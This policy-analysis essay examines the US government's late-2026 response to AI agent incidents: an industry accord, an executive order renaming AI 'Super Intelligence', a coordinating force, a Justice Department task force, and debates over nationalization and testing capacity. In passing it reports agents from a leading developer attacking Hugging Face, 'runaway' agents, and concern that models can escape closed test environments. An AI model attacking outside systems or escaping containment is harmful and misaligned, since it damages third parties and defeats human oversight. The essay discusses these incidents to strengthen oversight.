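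The promise about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The promise about audits is weaker than it looks, because a system can work as its designers intended and still be dangerous. Mythos found software flaws because it was good at programming, so an auditor who asked only whether it did what Anthropic wanted would have found little to object to.

The arrangement resembles the way public companies handle their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee. Those audits are credible because the law requires them, accounting standards define what the auditor must check, and a regulator inspects the auditors. AI has no comparable standards yet. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told Burke that there is no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Earlier methods checked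 whether the final booking was correct, but an agent could pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way, so the tester has to examine every step.

In the accord's defense, it was quick. Congress would have needed months or years to pass a law on agents, while six competitors accepted the same promises within weeks of the worst disclosures. A public promise may also have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that falsely claimed to have auditors. But someone would first have to notice the deception, and by November 8 the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. Burke notes that they can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. The accord therefore depends on the same cooperation that the government already had in the spring.

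### An order about a word

On the day of the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it directs executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order doesn't cover the wording of statutes, so the Pentagon committee that Congress created to plan for AGI can keep "Artificial Intelligence" in its legal name.

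The order gives no agency more staff, money or power. It also creates confusion, because researchers already use "super intelligence" more narrowly, to mean a future system that outthinks everyone. An official who now reads a report on the risks of super intelligence can't tell from the title whether it concerns such a system or a chatbot used by a tax office.

In late November Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, would soon make the term mandatory, and in October he had called people who say "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY" (Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*). The SEC could do more for readiness by requiring listed AI developers to tell investors when their agents attack outside systems.

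### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4 under Jay Clayton, may be more useful. It has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. STL.News reports that it is also expected to review how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches, and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027, 200 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

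The review addresses a gap, since nobody has had a general duty to tell the government about a runaway agent. But the most useful answer may be a requirement to report such incidents within a day or two, with penalties for failing to report. Limiting the review to existing legal powers could exclude that option, because it would probably take an act of Congress.

Clayton is a lawyer, not an AI specialist, so he will need other people's expertise to judge what a model can do. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* recounts that he helped set up the cybersecurity practice at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and was later the US attorney in Manhattan, where his office handled espionage cases and threats to critical infrastructure. This background is useful because the accord relies on auditors and internal controls, and a former SEC chairman knows how companies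 get around both.

Lack of time may be a bigger problem. Clayton had been director of national intelligence for two months when he also took charge of the Force. The three officials who help him lead it also have other offices to run. Press accounts of the launch mention no budget. The Uranium Committee of 1939 started with almost no money, and a serious program didn't begin for another two years.

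The Force gives the president one person to ask, which he lacked during the disputes over Mythos and the export controls. Companies and agencies should at least know whom to call. It is less certain whether Clayton can overrule a cabinet secretary. According to the *Hindustan Times*, his superior has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", which could discourage officials from passing them on.

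### Prosecutors and testers

The Justice Department's task force dates from an October 13 memorandum, three weeks before the public announcement. The Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General lead it, and the FBI and the department's National Security Division take part. The task force is to coordinate cases and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful uses of AI and on judging companies' efforts to comply with the law. It will also advise on new laws, provided these promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". According to the National Law Review, it takes over the work of an AI task force that the department announced in January, so it is partly a reorganization.

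Guidance of this kind could clarify when a company is to blame for what its agents do, a question the July attack raised. The *National Law Review* finds no separate requirement for approval in the memorandum, but it expects the rule that prosecutors notify the task force to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. These effects could determine whether charges are filed in a case involving a company close to the White House.

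CAISI, the federal office with the best claim to understand AI agents, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House removed its director, Collin Burns, in April, and Burke reports that his successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the center's parent agency, has also been its acting director. Other employees have left too. The center's allocation is still $10 million a year, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it.

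Two former officials told Burke anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center influence and money. Both could happen. UK AISI's closeness to the prime minister is an argument for the change, but the American center no longer publishes its assessments, so people outside the White House may be unable to tell whether someone has changed a finding.

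The table separates what each measure added from what it renamed or rearranged.

| Measure | What is new | Added money, staff or legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Accord, September 29 | Public promises by six companies | None reported |
| Executive Order 14434, September 29 | An official term | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | One coordinator and a report with a deadline | No budget reported |
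| Justice Department task force, October 13 | Shared priorities and planned guidance for prosecutors | Uses existing prosecutors and laws |
| CAISI becomes CAISSI | A name and an informal link to the White House | None; it has lost staff |

None of the five gives an official the power to stop a dangerous test or training run. For now, they improve coordination, which is useful when agencies have capacity to coordinate. The White House has also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on the risks, so more proposals may follow.

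In a letter on October 14, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican behind the Pentagon's AGI committee, urged the administration to go further by setting federal safety standards and requiring independent testing. They want agencies to check whether models can escape from closed test environments, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Testing for escape before a model goes into a large trial is the measure that best fits what happened in July. The letter can't compel this testing, but the Democrats who take over both chambers in January could put it into a bill, which Trump could veto.

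### Whether AI is the Manhattan Project's opposite

The incidents renewed an argument about who should be in charge of AI. In an October 8 essay, republished in Mint as *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, the Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan called the Manhattan Project and the development of AI "polar opposites". She argues that the government started the bomb project, supervised all of it and understood the science, while private companies started, funded and carried out AI development. Noonan thinks no senior part of the government has shown a full or timely grasp of what the companies are doing.

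She also says the AI companies lack the bomb makers' excuse for haste. Oppenheimer's team worked during a war, and the government hoped to end it without an invasion that could have caused millions of casualties. When a few of his scientists feared that the test would ignite the atmosphere, he had others review the calculations. She compares AI's leaders to Dr. Frankenstein and says they admit that their work may cause a disaster but compete anyway, partly for the richest stock offering.

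Altman has encouraged the comparison that Noonan attacks. In 2015 he proposed to Elon Musk a Manhattan Project for AI with about 50 of the best researchers, according to a Chinese account of her essay (凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026)). When Vanity Fair asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused every developer at once, he said that talks about this would first need "things like antitrust exemptions". Noonan scorns this answer as a lawyer's evasion, but it is also a fair point, because only the government can grant such exemptions.

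Noonan is right about 1943 but not about 1939, when the warning came from outside the government and officials couldn't judge it. The government came to understand the bomb by hiring scientists, engineers and companies that understood it. It could do the same for AI, so AI's private origins are a poor explanation for the government's ignorance. They do explain why the government now stays ignorant unless it makes an effort to learn. Groves learned of a failed machine at Oak Ridge because he was responsible for it, while Clayton has to hope that a company will tell him about a failure.

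The historian Adam Tooze has a different objection to the comparison. In a Financial Times column, he argues that when the White House links the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, the memory of Los Alamos makes the present seem both urgent and reassuring. He thinks the present is more like the 1950s, when the hydrogen bomb made the end of civilization a practical possibility, and like *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's film about the madness of nuclear deterrence.

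Even that comparison leaves out the role of money. The main figures in AI are business leaders with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe and asked for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their lead. Technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash, but the race for AGI has since tied them to Wall Street. Tooze also finds the slogan ironic, because the Manhattan Project opened an era of government-funded university research, which the Trump administration and Musk strongly oppose.

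His own figures complicate the contrast. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race from 1940 to 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would keep coming. Private interest distorted nuclear policy as well, and the dangers that Kubrick mocked arose under government control. The difference now is that an order to halt a frontier model could hurt millions of investors, who would oppose it, whereas the Army could have closed Hanford without causing a fall in share prices.

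### The case for nationalization

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, argued on October 30 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that the government should end private ownership of these companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and doesn't think a few billionaires should control one. When readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He rejects the model France used in the 1980s, when it paid industrialists large sums for the companies it nationalized. He sees nationalization as a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to do it.

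Part of Ackerman's argument is about who sets the acceptable level of harm. Anthropic has been promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to cause any harm below those limits. That is unfair, because a threshold for emergency action doesn't legalize smaller harms, and victims could still sue. The bill would also give regulators a power that the accord lacks. But he has a point that a company the limits would bind shouldn't be the main source of the numbers.

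He also argues that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something that could cause extinction or inflating their value before they sell shares. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and readers can't check whether that estimate is honest. Public ownership would open the laboratories to officials but not necessarily to the public, as the secrecy of the Manhattan Project showed.

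The legal route is much harder than he suggests. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The part of the Defense Production Act that allowed the government to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A new law could solve some of these problems, but the government would still have to pay the owners.

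Ackerman's politics make the practical objection more serious. He dislikes how deeply AI has become embedded in the security agencies, yet a seizure in 2026 would have put AI under the president who commands them. Altman had said in August that control of AI by a single company or government would be "very, very bad". News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) points out that OpenAI keeps its own models closed, so the warning applies to him as well. His warning is still a good objection to a seizure because, as Katzke and Futerman argued, a few people with decisive power are dangerous whoever employs them.

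Ownership would not give the government a monopoly either. On July 27 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Soft nationalization, which would leave several companies in place, avoids some of these difficulties, but it needs the kind of technical staff the government has been losing.

### The risk of not being first

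The administration wants companies to stay in the lead and the government to help them. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Reuters, relayed by STL.News). On October 1, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry to counter China and protect critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

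Kimi K3 supports this argument somewhat. If Chinese developers are close behind, a long American pause might leave them with the most capable models. A lead also helps with defense when the leader uses it well. Project Glasswing, for example, depended on defenders getting the best model first.

But Clayton does not weigh the risk of being second, which may be high, against the risk of arriving first with agents that nobody can contain, which may be higher. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a leading American developer, so American leadership did not prevent the attack. His argument would be stronger if he said how large a lead the country needs and how much of it to spend on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed. The accord sets no minimum period of testing before a release.

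Altman's public statements have the same gap. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that the risk of losing control of AI was unacceptable, according to the Chinese account of Noonan's essay. In early October he said that the world should accept some bad events, such as hacking and fraud, for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. The two statements are compatible, because fraud is far less serious than extinction. But somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable, and the owner of a company racing to be first is badly placed to do so.

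### Rebuilding expertise

Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary of October 29, argues that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now. This is the most persuasive of the four positions, because the other three all depend on that expertise. The government would need it to supervise a nationalized laboratory, to tell who is ahead in a race, or to recognize a bad audit under an accord.

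There are good arguments against this. Experts take years to recruit, and AI companies pay far more than a federal agency can. Officials may also fail to use the expertise they have, as seems to have happened with CAISI's in June. The government could spend less by letting independent firms examine the models and having officials read the results. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told Burke that the growth of these firms leaves the role of government testing unclear.

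Burke's example of a federal tester comes from the car industry, in which federal engineers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set standards from it. Manufacturers also test their cars, but the public doesn't have to rely on their results. A federal AI tester could repeat a sample of the private evaluations and use classified information to check the most dangerous abilities. It would need fewer people than a laboratory that tests everything, and a right of access that a company couldn't withdraw.

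The Super Intelligence Force includes the head of the government's personnel office, the official best placed to speed up hiring. Higher pay for a hundred specialists would cost very little compared with the Genesis Mission. In September, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) had asked for clear accountability and for safeguards that protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI, both of which depend on staff (*The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*). In May, Don Bacon, the Republican chairman of a House cyber subcommittee, said the administration had weakened CISA without realizing what the agency contributed to defense. His Democratic colleague James Walkinshaw said local governments and small infrastructure operators often can't afford to defend themselves (MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*).

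### Readiness in the second half of 2026

On the five abilities, the response to the agent incidents rates slightly worse than the response to Mythos.

| Ability | Mythos episode | Agent incidents | Main reason for the later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know | Fair | Poor | Public knowledge of the attacks came largely from company disclosures, some of them months late |
| To judge | Poor | Poor | The testing center has no permanent head, and agents have no standard test |
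| To decide | Fair | Fair | One official now coordinates policy, but his power over other departments is unclear |
| To act | Fair | Poor | Export controls don't reach a company's own tests, and the accord isn't enforceable |
| To withstand | Poor | Poor | No new defensive capacity came with the autumn measures |

The poor rating for acting is open to dispute. The president has wide emergency powers, and a company given a direct White House order in July might well have obeyed it, as Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department in June. The rating is poor because no official had a clear legal basis for such an order or a prepared way of giving it. The rating for knowing could also be too harsh if companies privately warned intelligence agencies. In that case, the government had the information but made little visible use of it for two months.

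Of the government's abilities, decision-making is the most likely to improve soon. The Pentagon committee's report on AGI is due on January 31, 2027, and the Force's report is due about a day later. Congress will then have two official accounts of what the government should do about advanced AI, and its new leaders can call the people who wrote them to testify.
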